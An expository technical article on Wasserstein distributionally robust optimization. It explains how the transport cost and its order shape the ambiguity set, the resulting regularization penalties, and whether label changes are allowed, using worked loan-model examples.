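# How the transport cost determines which distribution shifts Wasserstein robustness covers

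## What does the transport cost decide?

Distributionally robust optimization is a method for making decisions or fitting statistical models when the distribution behind the data is uncertain. It minimizes the largest expected loss over a set of distributions, rather than the expected loss under a single one. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, credit the idea to Herbert Scarf, who asked in 1958 how much stock a newsvendor should order when he knows only the mean and variance of demand. Early work likewise used sets containing every distribution with given moments. A later line of work, starting with Pflug and Wozabal in 2007, uses the distributions that can be reached from the data by moving probability mass, with a limit on the total transport cost. The modeler chooses the transport cost, which determines how much each move counts toward that limit.

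Suppose a bank wants to predict whether an applicant will repay a loan. It has n past cases $z_i = (x_i, y_i)$, where $x_i$ holds the inputs (income, existing debt) and $y_i$ is the label (repaid or not). A model with weights w has loss $\ell(w; z)$ on case z. The usual procedure picks the w with the lowest average loss on the sample. This average is the expected loss under the empirical distribution $P_n$, which puts probability 1/n on each case.

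The trouble is that the bank will use the model on other people. Even if future applicants come from the same population, the sample gives too rosy a picture. Blanchet, Murthy and Nguyen (2021), in *Statistical Analysis of Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Estimators*, show that the best achievable loss on a sample is, on average, no higher than the best achievable loss in the population, while the fitted model's true loss is no lower. And future applicants may well come from a different population. Shafiee, Aolaritei and colleagues (2023), in *New Perspectives on Regularization and Computation in Optimal Transport-Based Distributionally Robust Optimization*, treat both gaps with the same minimax problem:

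$$\min_w \; \sup_{Q \in \mathcal{U}} \; E_Q[\ell(w; Z)].$$

The set $\mathcal{U}$ is the ambiguity set. People often picture an adversary who sees w and then picks the distribution Q in $\mathcal{U}$ on which w does worst. According to *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2015), a good set should be rich enough to contain the true distribution with high confidence and small enough to leave out pathological ones, which would make the decision needlessly cautious. Choosing the right size isn't enough to achieve both, because two sets of similar size can contain quite different distributions.

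### Moving mass at a price

If $P_n$ is n equal piles of sand and Q is another arrangement of the same sand, a coupling π of the two is a plan for turning the first arrangement into the second. Formally, π is a joint distribution of a pair (Z, Z′) in which Z has distribution $P_n$ and Z′ has distribution Q. It specifies how much mass moves from each origin to each destination, and it may split a pile among several destinations.

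The transport cost c(z, z′) gives the price of moving one unit of mass from z to z′. It is never negative, it may be infinite, and staying put costs nothing: c(z, z) = 0. The optimal-transport discrepancy is the total bill under the cheapest plan,

$$D_c(P_n, Q) = \inf_{\pi} \; E_\pi[c(Z, Z')],$$

where the infimum runs over all couplings of $P_n$ and Q. Most papers build the cost from a ground metric d, a distance between data points, by raising it to a power p ≥ 1 called the order. With $c = d^p$, the p-th root of the discrepancy is the Wasserstein distance $W_p$. The ambiguity set then contains every Q with $W_p(P_n, Q) \le \rho$, or equivalently $D_c(P_n, Q) \le \rho^p$. The radius ρ is in units of distance. The conversion is easy to get wrong in practice, and SkWDRO's *Recipe for a good ground-cost for Wasserstein-DRO*, a guide to a software library for these problems, warns that anyone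 who changes the power must change the radius with it. Papers with a squared cost often write δ for the budget itself, so that δ = ρ².

Finding the worst Q directly looks hopeless. The supremum runs over infinitely many distributions, and Shafiee and colleagues note that merely checking whether a given distribution belongs to the set is #P-hard, which rules out any efficient general method unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory fails. Fortunately the worst-case loss has a second expression:

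$$\sup_{Q:\, D_c(P_n,Q) \le \rho^p} E_Q[\ell(w;Z)] \;=\; \inf_{\lambda \ge 0} \Big\{ \lambda \rho^p + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \sup_{z} \big[\ell(w;z) - \lambda\, c(z_i, z)\big] \Big\}.$$

This dual formula holds for any positive radius under mild conditions. The average loss on the data must be finite, the cost must be lower semicontinuous, and the loss must be upper semicontinuous in z. Roughly, semicontinuity here means that the cost can't jump up at a limit and the loss can't jump down. The formula replaces a search over distributions with a search over a single number λ and a separate search for each data point.

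The number λ converts transport cost into loss. The adversary moves each data point to the destination that maximizes the loss minus λ times the transport cost of the move. If no move increases the loss by more than λ times its transport cost, the point stays where it is. The outer minimization then sets λ to the value at which the adversary just uses up the budget, or to zero if the budget is larger than the adversary can use.

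The adversary has one budget for all the data points and uses it where the loss rises fastest per unit of transport cost. For example, suppose two data points, A and B, each carry half the mass, and each can move to one destination at a transport cost of 2 per unit of mass. Moving raises the loss by 6 at A and by 2 at B. With a budget of 1.5, the adversary first moves all of A's mass, which uses 2 × ½ = 1. The remaining 0.5 is enough to move half of B's mass. The expected loss rises by 3 from A and 0.5 from B, or 3.5 in total. The dual formula gives the same figure at λ = 1. The budget term contributes 1.5, A contributes ½(6 − 2) = 2, and B contributes nothing because its loss increase of 2 equals λ times its transport cost.

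### Forbidden moves, cheap directions and long distances

The cost enters the dual formula in one place only, the term $\lambda\, c(z_i, z)$, but it does three separate jobs there.

An infinite transport cost forbids a move, however large the radius. In the general recipe from Shafiee and colleagues, each data point has a region that its mass may not leave, and moving mass outside that region has infinite cost. The most common use is to assign infinite cost to label changes. A high but finite cost limits how much mass can move. If moving mass from any data point to some region costs at least C per unit, then no distribution in the set can give that region a probability above $\rho^p / C$. For example, if $\rho^p = 1$ and $C = 20$, the probability is at most 5%. A larger radius raises this limit.

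The transport cost can also be lower in some directions than in others. A bank that believes incomes will drift while its applicants' debts stay much the same can assign a low cost to changes in income and a high cost to changes in debt. Kuhn and colleagues require only that the cost from a point to itself be zero, so the cost between two different points may also be zero, in which case the radius does not limit how much probability mass can move between them. Shafiee and colleagues rule this out by requiring a positive cost between any two different points. Even the choice among standard norms can matter. In a portfolio test in *Multi-period Mean-Expectile Portfolio Optimization under Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2026), measuring distance by the largest single coordinate change gave every admissible portfolio the same robustness penalty, so the penalty did not affect which portfolio was chosen.

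Finally, the order determines how fast the transport cost grows with distance. Consider 100 data points on a line, and suppose the outermost one moves 10 units further out while the rest stay put. The Wasserstein distance is 10/100 = 0.1 at order 1 and √(10²/100) = 1 at order 2. If every point instead moves 0.4 units in the same direction, the distance is 0.4 at either order. With a radius of 0.5, order 1 admits both changes and order 2 admits only the second. For the same ground metric and radius, the order-2 set always lies inside the order-1 set, and the shifts that only order 1 admits are mostly those that move a little mass a long way.

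The order must also suit the loss. If the loss grows with the square of the distance while the cost grows linearly, then for every λ, moving data far enough raises the loss by more than λ times the cost, and the worst-case loss is infinite unless the data are bounded. SkWDRO therefore advises choosing the power based on how the loss behaves in its worst regions.

Fonseca and Junca (2025), in *Scenario-based Regularization*, construct a one-dimensional problem in which the order changes the decision. The problem has two equally good true solutions. At intermediate radii, robust optimization of order 1 tended to settle near one of them and order 2 near the other. Average losses on fresh data were similar, but the order-2 solution consistently had larger extreme losses across many training samples and a range of radii. The example is evidence that the order can matter a good deal, but because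 it was built to bring out this difference, it is rather weak evidence that order 1 is safer elsewhere.

### Four kinds of shift

People concerned with deployment usually describe a distribution shift by what changes in the joint distribution of inputs and labels, which factors as P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x).

| Shift | What changes | What stays fixed | In the loan example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(x), the distribution of inputs | P(y \| x) | Poorer people apply, but repayment at each level of income and debt is as before |
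| Conditional shift | P(y \| x), the distribution of labels given inputs | Often P(x), though not necessarily | A recession makes the same kind of applicant less likely to repay |
| Label shift | P(y), the proportions of the labels | P(x \| y) | Defaulters become more common but look the way defaulters always looked |
| Subpopulation shift | The proportions of groups already in the data | The distribution within each group | More applications come from one region |

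These categories overlap. Label shift is a subpopulation shift whose groups are the labels, and it normally changes both P(x) and P(y | x) as a side effect.

A transport cost is defined on moves of single cases, not directly on these four categories of shift. A case whose income is changed keeps its label, so a change to the inputs alone can still alter P(y | x) at the case's new inputs. One therefore has to work out, for each transport cost, which of the four shifts it allows and how much of each.

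A distance-based cost is a rather awkward fit for subpopulation shift. Suppose the applicants form two tight clusters 10 units apart, each with half the mass. Raising one cluster's share to 60% moves a tenth of the total mass 10 units, for an order-1 transport cost of 1. Moving every applicant by one unit has the same cost. These are very different events for the bank, and the first may be far more likely. *TPO* (2026), which trains language models on human preference data from several groups, avoids the problem by handling the group proportions separately. It sets the cost of moving mass between any two different groups to 1, because the groups have no natural geometry, and keeps ordinary Wasserstein balls for changes within each group.

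### One radius, two costs

Suppose there are two observed inputs, (0, 0) and (3, 0), each with probability ½, and the labels stay fixed. In deployment both inputs shift by (2, 0), so the new distribution puts probability ½ on each of (2, 0) and (5, 0). The radius is 1.

The first cost is the squared Euclidean distance. For equally weighted points on a line, pairing the two sets in sorted order minimizes this cost (Chen and Paschalidis, 2020, *Distributionally Robust Learning*). Here, that plan moves each point two units to the right, at an average cost of (4 + 4)/2 = 4. The only other way to match whole points sends (0, 0) to (5, 0) and (3, 0) to (2, 0), at an average cost of (25 + 1)/2 = 13. Plans that split the mass have costs between these two. The Wasserstein distance is therefore √4 = 2, which exceeds the radius, so the set excludes the shifted distribution.

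The second cost divides differences in the first coordinate by 4 and doubles differences in the second before computing the squared distance. This is a simple Mahalanobis cost, one that weights directions unequally. The same displacement now has length 2/4 = 0.5, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.5 and the shifted distribution is well inside the set.

The second cost also excludes some shifts that the first covers. If both points instead move by (0, 0.8), the Euclidean distance is 0.8, within the radius, but the reweighted distance is 1.6, outside it. So neither set contains the other. Raising the Euclidean radius to 2 would cover the first shift, but the model would then also have to be robust to shifts of the same length in every other direction.

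Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn use results on how quickly samples converge to their source to find a radius at which the set contains the data-generating distribution with a chosen confidence. This radius accounts for the error from having a finite sample, but it doesn't guarantee that the set covers a deployment population that has drifted away from the source. That depends on how large the transport cost of the particular drift is.

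### Sets that only reweight the data

The main alternative defines the ambiguity set by a divergence, a measure that compares the probabilities two distributions assign to the same outcomes. The Kullback–Leibler and Pearson χ² divergences are infinite if Q gives positive probability to an outcome that has none under the reference distribution, so a ball defined by either one around an empirical distribution contains only reweightings of the observed cases. Total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, allows mass on unobserved points, although Kuhn and colleagues report that most of the literature uses a restricted version that forbids it.

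In the two-point example, the shifted inputs (2, 0) and (5, 0) do not occur in the sample, so no Kullback–Leibler ball around the data contains the shifted distribution, whatever the radius. The total variation distance between the shifted distribution and the data is 1, the maximum, and it would still be 1 if the displacement were 0.002 instead of 2. Chen and Paschalidis attribute this to the lack of any notion of closeness between data points. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn point out that, for the same reason, a Kullback–Leibler ball around a finite sample never contains the true distribution when that distribution is continuous.

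Reweighting often suits subpopulation shift, however, because the groups are already in the data and only their shares change. The two approaches overlap when the transport cost is 1 for every move, regardless of distance. The optimal-transport discrepancy then becomes total variation, which *TPO* uses for its group proportions. Moving mass is also not always the better model of uncertainty. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) finds that an order-1 Wasserstein set may be a poor choice for an inventory problem, and that a decision can be robust by one measure and fragile by another.

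## How does the cost become a penalty on the model?

For linear models, the worst-case loss is often the ordinary training loss plus a penalty on the size of the weights. Adding such a penalty is called regularization, and it is the standard way to keep a model from fitting chance patterns in its sample. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani (2019), in *Regularization via Mass Transportation*, trace the link between robustness and regularization to El Ghaoui and Lebret's work on least squares with uncertain data. When the uncertainty is described by a Wasserstein ball, the transport cost determines how the penalty measures the size of the weights.

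We assume until the next section that label changes have infinite cost, so the adversary can move only the inputs. A linear model predicts $w^\top x$. In regression the loss depends on the error $w^\top x - y$. In classification with labels +1 and −1 it depends on the score $y\, w^\top x$, which is positive when the model classifies the example correctly. In both cases the loss is a function L of one number, and moving an input by Δ changes that number by $w^\top \Delta$, up to sign.

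### The order-1 penalty

Let ‖Δ‖ be the length that the cost assigns to a move. The most that a move of length one can change the prediction is the dual norm of w,

$$\|w\|_* = \max\{\, w^\top \Delta : \|\Delta\| \le 1 \,\}.$$

Suppose also that L has Lipschitz constant G, the smallest number such that L never changes by more than G per unit change in its argument. Then a move of length t raises the loss by at most $G\,\|w\|_*\, t$.

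Gao, Chen and Kleywegt (2017), in *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Statistical Learning*, put this bound into the dual formula, in which the adversary pays λ per unit of transport cost. If λ is at least $G\|w\|_*$, no move is worth its price, so every data point stays put and the formula gives the training loss plus λρ. If λ is any smaller, a long enough move gains more than it costs, and the gain grows without limit as the move gets longer. The smallest usable λ is therefore $G\|w\|_*$, and

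$$\sup_{W_1(P_n,Q)\le\rho} E_Q[\ell(w;Z)] \;=\; \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(w;z_i) \;+\; \rho\, G\, \|w\|_* .$$

The second half of the argument requires that probability mass can move long distances and that the slope of the loss approaches G far from the origin in at least one direction. Every convex Lipschitz loss on the real line meets the slope condition. Gao and colleagues assume the slope condition directly, so their result also covers some losses that aren't convex.

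The constant G is 1 for the absolute error, the logistic loss, and the hinge loss max(0, 1 − score) of support vector machines. For the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, G is the threshold where the linear part begins. For quantile regression at level τ, G = max(τ, 1 − τ), so the penalty for a model of the 90th percentile is 0.9ρ‖w‖$_*$. In each case, the radius of the ambiguity set serves as the regularization weight.

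Many practitioners penalize the squared Euclidean norm, $c\|w\|_2^2$, as the standard support vector machine does. The order-1 problem doesn't produce this penalty, but Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues note that for every ρ there is a c that gives the same solution, and vice versa. Equating the slopes of the two penalties at a nonzero solution gives $\rho = 2c\|w\|_2$. This radius depends on the fitted weights, so calculating it from c requires training the model first.

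The dual norm matters at other orders too. Wu, Li and Mao (2022), in *On Generalization and Regularization via Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, use the fact that, at any order, when Q ranges over a Wasserstein ball of radius ρ, the distribution of the score $w^\top x$ ranges over a one-dimensional Wasserstein ball of radius ρ‖w‖$_*$. A linear model's loss depends on the inputs only through this score. Moves that leave the score unchanged use transport budget without changing the loss, so a shift inside the ambiguity set may still have no influence on the fitted model.

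### Which norm gives which penalty

The dual norm is largest when the weights point in a direction where movement has a low transport cost. We can illustrate this with w = (3, −1, 0.5) by finding the most damaging move of length one under each cost.

| Length of a move | Most damaging move of length 1 | Penalty on w | Value for w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest coordinate change | (1, −1, 1) | Sum of absolute weights (Lasso) | 4.5 |
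| Euclidean length | (0.94, −0.31, 0.16) | Euclidean norm | 3.20 |
| Sum of absolute coordinate changes | (1, 0, 0) | Largest absolute weight | 3 |
| Largest Euclidean length within a group, with groups {1, 2} and {3} | (0.95, −0.32, 1) | Sum of the groups' Euclidean norms (group Lasso) | 3.66 |

Under the largest-coordinate cost, changing all three inputs by one unit has the same cost as changing one of them. The adversary therefore changes them all, each in its damaging direction, and the total damage is 3 + 1 + 0.5. The resulting penalty is the Lasso, which statisticians use because it tends to set many weights to exactly zero. Under the sum-of-coordinates cost, changing one input leaves less room to change the others, so the adversary changes only the input with the largest weight. The Euclidean cost lies between these two, and its most damaging move is parallel to w.

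The group cost combines two of these rules. Inputs within a group share a Euclidean budget, so the gain from the most damaging move is the Euclidean norm of that group's weights. Across groups, the cost counts only the largest movement, so each group can use the full budget and the gains add up to √10 + 0.5 ≈ 3.66. Training with this penalty can set all the weights of a group to zero, which is useful when inputs come in blocks, such as all the data a bank buys from one credit agency. If the cost added the lengths of the group movements instead of taking the largest, the penalty would be the largest group norm of the weights.

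These differences can change which model is chosen. Suppose that weights (3, 0, 0) and (1.5, 1.5, 1.5) have the same training loss. The first has the lower penalty under the largest-coordinate cost, at 3 against 4.5. The second has the lower penalty under the Euclidean cost, at 2.60 against 3, and by a wider margin under the sum-of-coordinates cost, at 1.5 against 3. So a model that spreads its weight over many inputs is fragile if all the inputs may go wrong together, but rather safe if they go wrong one at a time. People usually choose the Lasso because they want a short list of inputs, and few of them probably have in mind the corresponding shift, in which every measurement is off at once.

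A radius tuned for one norm doesn't carry over to another. For a model with 100 weights all equal to 1, the first three penalties are 100, 10 and 1. The largest-coordinate cost gives the largest ambiguity set of the three at the same ρ, because no move is longer under it than under the other two.

### Squared loss with a squared cost

Because the squared loss outgrows an order-1 cost, it needs a ball of order 2 or higher. At order 2 there is again an exact formula. Write $r_i = w^\top x_i - y_i$ for the error on case i and RMSE for the root mean squared error on the training data. Then

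$$\sup_{W_2(P_n,Q)\le\rho} E_Q\big[(w^\top X - Y)^2\big] \;=\; \big(\mathrm{RMSE} + \rho\,\|w\|_*\big)^2 .$$

Moving case i by $\Delta_i$ adds $w^\top\Delta_i$ to its error. By the triangle inequality for root mean squares, the new RMSE is at most the old one plus the root mean square of the added errors. Each added error is at most ‖w‖$_*$ times the distance moved, and the budget limits the root mean square distance to ρ. The right-hand side is therefore an upper bound. The same argument holds if the adversary splits a case's mass among several destinations.

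The adversary can reach the bound by moving every case along the single most damaging direction, by a signed distance of $\rho\, r_i/\mathrm{RMSE}$. Suppose the bank predicts its loss on a loan, in thousands of dollars, and its errors on four past cases are 7, −7, 1 and −1, so the RMSE is 5. If ‖w‖$_*$ = 2 and ρ = 0.5, the first two cases move 0.7 units in opposite directions, and the last two move 0.1 units, also in opposite directions. Each error grows by 20% in magnitude, giving 8.4, −8.4, 1.2 and −1.2. The mean squared error rises from 25 to 36, which matches the formula.

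Minimizing the square is the same as minimizing RMSE + ρ‖w‖$_*$, which has a practical advantage. Chu, Lin and Toh (2024), in *Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization and its tractable regularization formulations*, point out that the right weight on a Lasso penalty normally depends on how noisy the data are, and that several earlier papers removed this dependence by taking the square root of the average squared loss. They also write the results for the two orders as one formula. For an order r and a suitable loss, the worst-case loss is

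$$\Big[\big(\text{average loss}\big)^{1/r} + \rho\, \times \text{penalty}\Big]^r .$$

Wu and colleagues prove this form at every order r above 1 for the r-th powers of a short list of functions, including the absolute error, the hinge loss, and the amount by which an error exceeds a tolerance band. When r is 2, this covers the squared hinge loss, another common choice for classifiers. They also prove that, for whole-number orders, the functions on the list and their constant multiples are the only nonnegative, convex, Lipschitz functions for which the form holds.

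### What the worst-case distributions look like

At order 1, a worst-case distribution may not exist, but Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues construct distributions that come arbitrarily close to the worst case. The adversary changes only one data point, splitting off a share γ of its mass and moving that share a distance nρ/γ in the most damaging direction. The moved mass is γ/n of the total, so the transport cost is ρ for any γ. As γ shrinks, the mass travels further, the slope of the loss along most of the path approaches G, and the increase in expected loss approaches ρG‖w‖$_*$.

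With realistic numbers, this shift looks implausible. Suppose the bank has 1,000 past cases, measures inputs in standard deviations, and sets ρ = 0.1. At γ = 1%, the adversary moves one hundred-thousandth of the total mass 10,000 standard deviations away. No lender will ever meet an applicant that far from the rest. If the radius is meant to describe which populations might turn up, much of the order-1 set has no good reason to be included.

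How much this matters depends on the loss. The logistic loss approaches its steepest slope only as scores become infinitely bad, so the adversary needs the absurd applicant to get the full penalty. The absolute error has its steepest slope at any nonzero error. In the four-case example, the average absolute error is 4, and moving each case half a unit in the direction that worsens its own error raises the average to 5, the value the order-1 formula gives. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues give a more general condition: if for every w at least one data point lies where the loss has its steepest slope, the adversary can move whole points and doesn't need to split mass. The hinge loss satisfies this condition when no linear model separates the two classes perfectly. The logistic loss never satisfies it, and neither does quantile regression for any quantile other than the median.

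At order 2 with squared loss, the individual moves look far more reasonable, since a long move uses up budget quickly. But each case moves in proportion to its own error, and cases with positive errors move in the opposite direction from cases with negative errors, so the moves enlarge the errors the model already makes. This isn't a covariate shift, because each case keeps its label while its inputs move, which changes the relation between inputs and labels.

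A recession or a change in marketing would more likely move everyone the same way. If all four cases move half a unit in the same direction, the transport distance is again 0.5, and the errors become 8, −6, 2 and 0. The mean squared error is then 26, compared with 36 in the worst case, so the common drift accounts for 1 of the 11 units of extra loss that the model is protected against. A user who cares mainly about common drift therefore gets much more protection than that drift requires, and may lose accuracy on the original population as a result.

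### How the order changes the penalty

The order matters most for cases the model already handles well. Suppose ρ = 0.5, and a classifier with hinge loss and ‖w‖$_*$ = 1 gives a single data point a score of 2. The loss is zero and stays zero until the point has moved a distance of 1 toward the decision boundary.

- At order 1, the formula gives a worst-case loss of 0.5. The adversary approaches this value by sending less and less mass further and further away.
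- At order 2, moving a share a of the mass a distance D uses a·D² of a budget of 0.25 and raises the expected loss by a(D − 1). The best choice is D = 2 with 6.25% of the mass, for a worst-case loss of 0.0625.
- At infinite order, where no mass may move further than ρ, the point can't reach the part where the loss rises, and the worst-case loss is 0.

Order 1 thus adds the same penalty wherever the data points are. At higher orders, a large margin between the data and the decision boundary reduces the amount added, which a norm penalty alone can't represent. Wu and colleagues show that for convex losses and orders above 1, a penalty of the form Cρ‖w‖$_*$ is exact in general only if the loss is linear or an absolute value, up to shifts and scaling. For those losses, the penalty is the same at every order, including infinite order.

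Two people can therefore train the same absolute-error model with the same penalty even if one is worried about a few extreme outliers and the other about small changes in every case. The fitted model and its penalty aren't enough to tell which set of shifts the designer had in mind.

At order 2, the worst case can again involve extreme outliers if the loss grows as fast as the cost. With the squared hinge loss and the same data point, the order-2 formula gives a worst-case loss of 0.25. Moving mass a distance D with the full budget yields 0.25(1 − 1/D)², which approaches 0.25 only as D goes to infinity. Shafiee and colleagues identify cases where this cannot happen. If the loss is the largest of finitely many concave functions of the data, and further regularity conditions hold, a worst-case distribution exists whenever the data space is bounded or the cost grows faster than linearly with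 distance. The hinge loss has this form, and its order-2 worst case in the example is at the finite distance D = 2.

A higher order also rules out some useful distributions. Li and Mao (2022), in *A General Wasserstein Framework for Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization*, observe that balls of order 2 and above exclude every distribution with a finite mean and an infinite variance. Financial returns may be that heavy-tailed, so a portfolio manager may want the order-1 set partly because it includes distributions with mass far from the data. As a compromise, they propose replacing the average distance moved with a risk measure of that distance. One version uses conditional value at risk, which here is the average over only the longest moves. This ball limits long moves more strictly than order 1 does but still admits heavy tails. For a bank whose inputs are incomes and debts within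 a known range, order 2 looks like the more sensible default, though this judgment is based on the shape of the two sets and is only weak evidence of accuracy in practice.

### When the formula is only an upper bound

The order-1 formula relies on points being able to move any distance. Suppose the inputs in the hinge-loss example are bounded, so that the data point can move at most 3 units. The adversary's best option is then to move one sixth of the mass the full 3 units, which raises the expected loss by 1/3 instead of 1/2. In the dual formula, λ falls from 1 to 2/3. The training loss plus ρG‖w‖$_*$ is still an upper bound, but it now protects against inputs that can't occur.

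Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues show how to compute the exact worst case for piecewise linear losses when the inputs have a known range, as pixel intensities do. On each linear piece, the slope of the loss in the inputs is a multiple of w. Their convex program splits this slope into two parts for every data point. The dual norm of the first part must not exceed λ, and the program adds a term equal to the largest value of the second part over the permitted inputs. If the inputs are unrestricted, that term is infinite unless the second part is zero, so λ must be at least the dual norm of the whole slope, and the norm penalty comes back. Bounded inputs can allow a smaller λ, but they don't always. In the absolute-error example, every case moved only half a unit, so a range that allows those moves doesn't change the penalty.

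Equality can also fail because the loss levels off. If a loss never exceeds 1, its worst-case expectation can't exceed 1, while the penalty grows in proportion to ρ. Chu and colleagues also point out that a Lipschitz condition alone can't give equality, because any number above the smallest valid constant satisfies the condition too. A proof also needs a condition such as convexity or a guarantee that the loss attains the slope the constant allows somewhere the adversary can use it.

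### Nonlinear models

One way to handle nonlinear models is to apply the linear formula to transformed inputs. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues do this with kernels, functions that give inner products between long feature vectors without computing the vectors. The model is linear in the features, so the penalty is again a norm of its weights. But the adversary can now move a case to a combination of features that no actual input produces, so the result is a conservative approximation to the original problem.

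For neural networks and other smooth models, the more common approach is to assume a small radius. Over a short distance, the loss on case i changes by roughly $\nabla_x \ell(w;z_i)^\top \Delta_i$, where $\nabla_x \ell$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the inputs. The best move of length t raises it by t times the dual norm of that gradient. The adversary then has to share a mean squared distance of ρ² among the cases, and it does best to move each one in proportion to its gradient norm. At order 2 this gives

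$$\sup_{W_2(P_n,Q)\le\rho} E_Q[\ell(w;Z)] \;\approx\; \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(w;z_i) \;+\; \rho\,\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \|\nabla_x \ell(w;z_i)\|_*^2}\,.$$

For any other order p above 1, the exponent inside the sum is p/(p − 1) instead of 2, and the root outside changes to match. The choice of norm has the same effect as it did for linear models, except that each case has its own gradient and therefore its own most damaging direction. For instance, a largest-coordinate cost penalizes the sum of the absolute partial derivatives. Gao and colleagues derive this gradient-norm penalty for a broad class of losses and recommend it as a principled way to regularize high-dimensional, nonconvex problems. Wu and colleagues list Bartl and co-authors (2020) among several other groups who have studied the same small-radius relation.

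In the four-case example, the gradient on case i is $2r_i w$, so the penalty is 2ρ‖w‖$_*$ times the RMSE. At ρ = 0.5, the approximate worst-case loss is 35 and the exact value is 36. At ρ = 0.05, the approximation is 26 and the exact value is 26.01. The gap shrinks with the square of the radius, which agrees with the general expansion that Shafiee and colleagues give.

Adding terms for curvature gives an upper bound at higher orders, but the bound needn't be accurate beyond the first-order term. Shafiee and colleagues illustrate this with the loss −z²/2, all the data at z = 0, and an order-3 ball. The loss is largest at z = 0, so moving the data can't raise it and the worst-case loss is 0. The bound is ρ²/2 because it penalizes the size of the curvature regardless of its sign.

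The gradient penalty can also understate the worst-case loss. If a network's loss is zero within 0.1 units of each training case and climbs steeply to 1 just beyond, the penalty is zero. But with an order-2 ball of radius 0.05, the adversary can move almost a quarter of the mass past the 0.1 edge, since 0.05²/0.1² = 0.25, and the worst-case loss is close to 0.25. The approximation would be accurate only at radii much smaller than 0.1, which may be too small to cover realistic shifts.

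## Should the worst case be allowed to change labels?

The norm penalties derived so far depend on an infinite price for changing a label. With a finite price, the adversary can change labels as well as inputs. Most papers that allow this use a separable cost, which charges for the two changes separately and adds the charges:

$$c\big((x,y),(x',y')\big) = \|x-x'\| + \kappa\,|y-y'| \quad \text{(regression)},$$

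$$c\big((x,y),(x',y')\big) = \|x-x'\| + \kappa\,\mathbf{1}\{y\neq y'\} \quad \text{(classification)}.$$

*Private and Distributionally Robust Federated Multiclass Classification* (2026), for example, still uses this form to cover errors in both inputs and labels.

In classification, κ is the distance an input could move for the same transport cost as flipping one label. In regression, it converts units of the label into units of input distance, so a bank that switches from thousands of dollars to dollars must divide κ by 1,000. Papers scale the label term differently. With labels +1 and −1, *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* uses κ|y − y′|, so a flip adds 2κ to the transport cost. *Distributionally Robust Logistic Regression* (Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2015) halves the difference, so a flip adds κ, as it does here. The order is 1 unless stated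 otherwise.

### What frozen labels imply

When κ is infinite, every distribution in the ambiguity set has the same label frequencies as the training data. If 25% of the bank's past borrowers defaulted, 25% default in every population the model is trained to withstand. In regression, no distribution in the set contains a label value absent from the training data.

In their 2019 paper on regularization, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues call this a counterintuitive model. They argue that standard regularization, which is the case of infinite κ, implicitly assumes that the recorded labels are exact. They consider that assumption untenable in most applications and suggest a finite κ. This is a fair criticism of the robust interpretation, but it doesn't count against the penalty itself, because someone can use the Lasso to prevent overfitting without believing anything about an adversary.

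The 2015 paper incorrectly made the stronger claim that, with κ infinite, no distribution in the set can give both labels to the same input, so the label must be a deterministic function of the input. For example, if the data consist of one case at x = 0 with label +1 and one at x = 1 with label −1, moving the first case to x = 1 has a transport cost of 0.5, and both labels then occur at x = 1. The 2019 paper keeps only the weaker claim about exact measurement.

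### Moving the inputs is not covariate shift

Under a feature-only cost, each training case keeps its label while its inputs change. This usually changes P(y | x), which covariate shift leaves fixed. *Learning Optimal Classification Trees Robust to Distribution Shifts* (2023) nevertheless uses a Wasserstein ball with this kind of cost to model covariate shift.

Suppose half of the bank's applicants have low incomes and 40% of these default, compared with 10% of those with high incomes. In deployment, the low-income share rises to 80%.

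| Population | Low-income share | Defaults among low incomes | Defaults among high incomes | Defaults overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 50% | 40% | 10% | 25% |
| True covariate shift | 80% | 40% | 10% | 34% |
| High-income cases moved at random, with their labels | 80% | 28.75% | 10% | 25% |

The true covariate shift changes the overall default rate, so under a feature-only cost it is infinitely far from the training data and no radius covers it. The feature-only set contains populations with an 80% low-income share, but in all of them at most 31.25% of low-income applicants default. The rate gets that high only if every defaulter is in the low-income group.

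With a finite κ, the set can include the covariate shift. If the two income groups are one unit apart, the optimal plan moves 30% of the mass between them and changes the labels of 9% of the total, at a transport cost of 0.3 + 0.09κ. So the set has to allow label changes to cover this shift, even though applicants at each income behave exactly as before.

With a feature-only cost, probability mass can move only within a label. When Q has the same label frequencies as the data, the order-p distance therefore splits up by label:

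$$W_p^p(P_n,Q) = \sum_y P_n(y)\; W_p^p\big(P_n(x\mid y),\,Q(x\mid y)\big).$$

The distance is infinite when the label frequencies differ, so the set consists only of changes in what defaulters and repayers look like, with one budget shared by both groups. Some authors use the name conditional shift only for this kind of change. *TAFFY* (2026), a paper on models for tabular data, simulates it by reweighting the rows of each class toward a different random point while holding the class proportions fixed. This also changes P(y | x). To simulate covariate shift, the paper reweights all rows toward a single point regardless of their labels, which leaves P(y | x) unchanged.

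A feature-only cost suits shifts that change the inputs but not the thing being classified. A photograph of a dog still shows a dog when the camera adds noise. If a credit agency starts to report debts differently, the same people still repay. In both cases, each example should keep its label when its input changes.

### What covariate shift requires instead

To model covariate shift, the adversary has to move the inputs and then draw new labels from P(y | x) at the new location. This replaces the loss of a single case with the conditional risk, the average loss over the labels that occur at x:

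$$r_w(x) = E\big[\ell(w;(x,Y)) \mid X = x\big].$$

The dual formula then applies to the inputs alone, with $r_w(x)$ in place of the loss:

$$\inf_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda\rho+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sup_x\big[r_w(x)-\lambda\|x-x_i\|\big]\Big\}.$$

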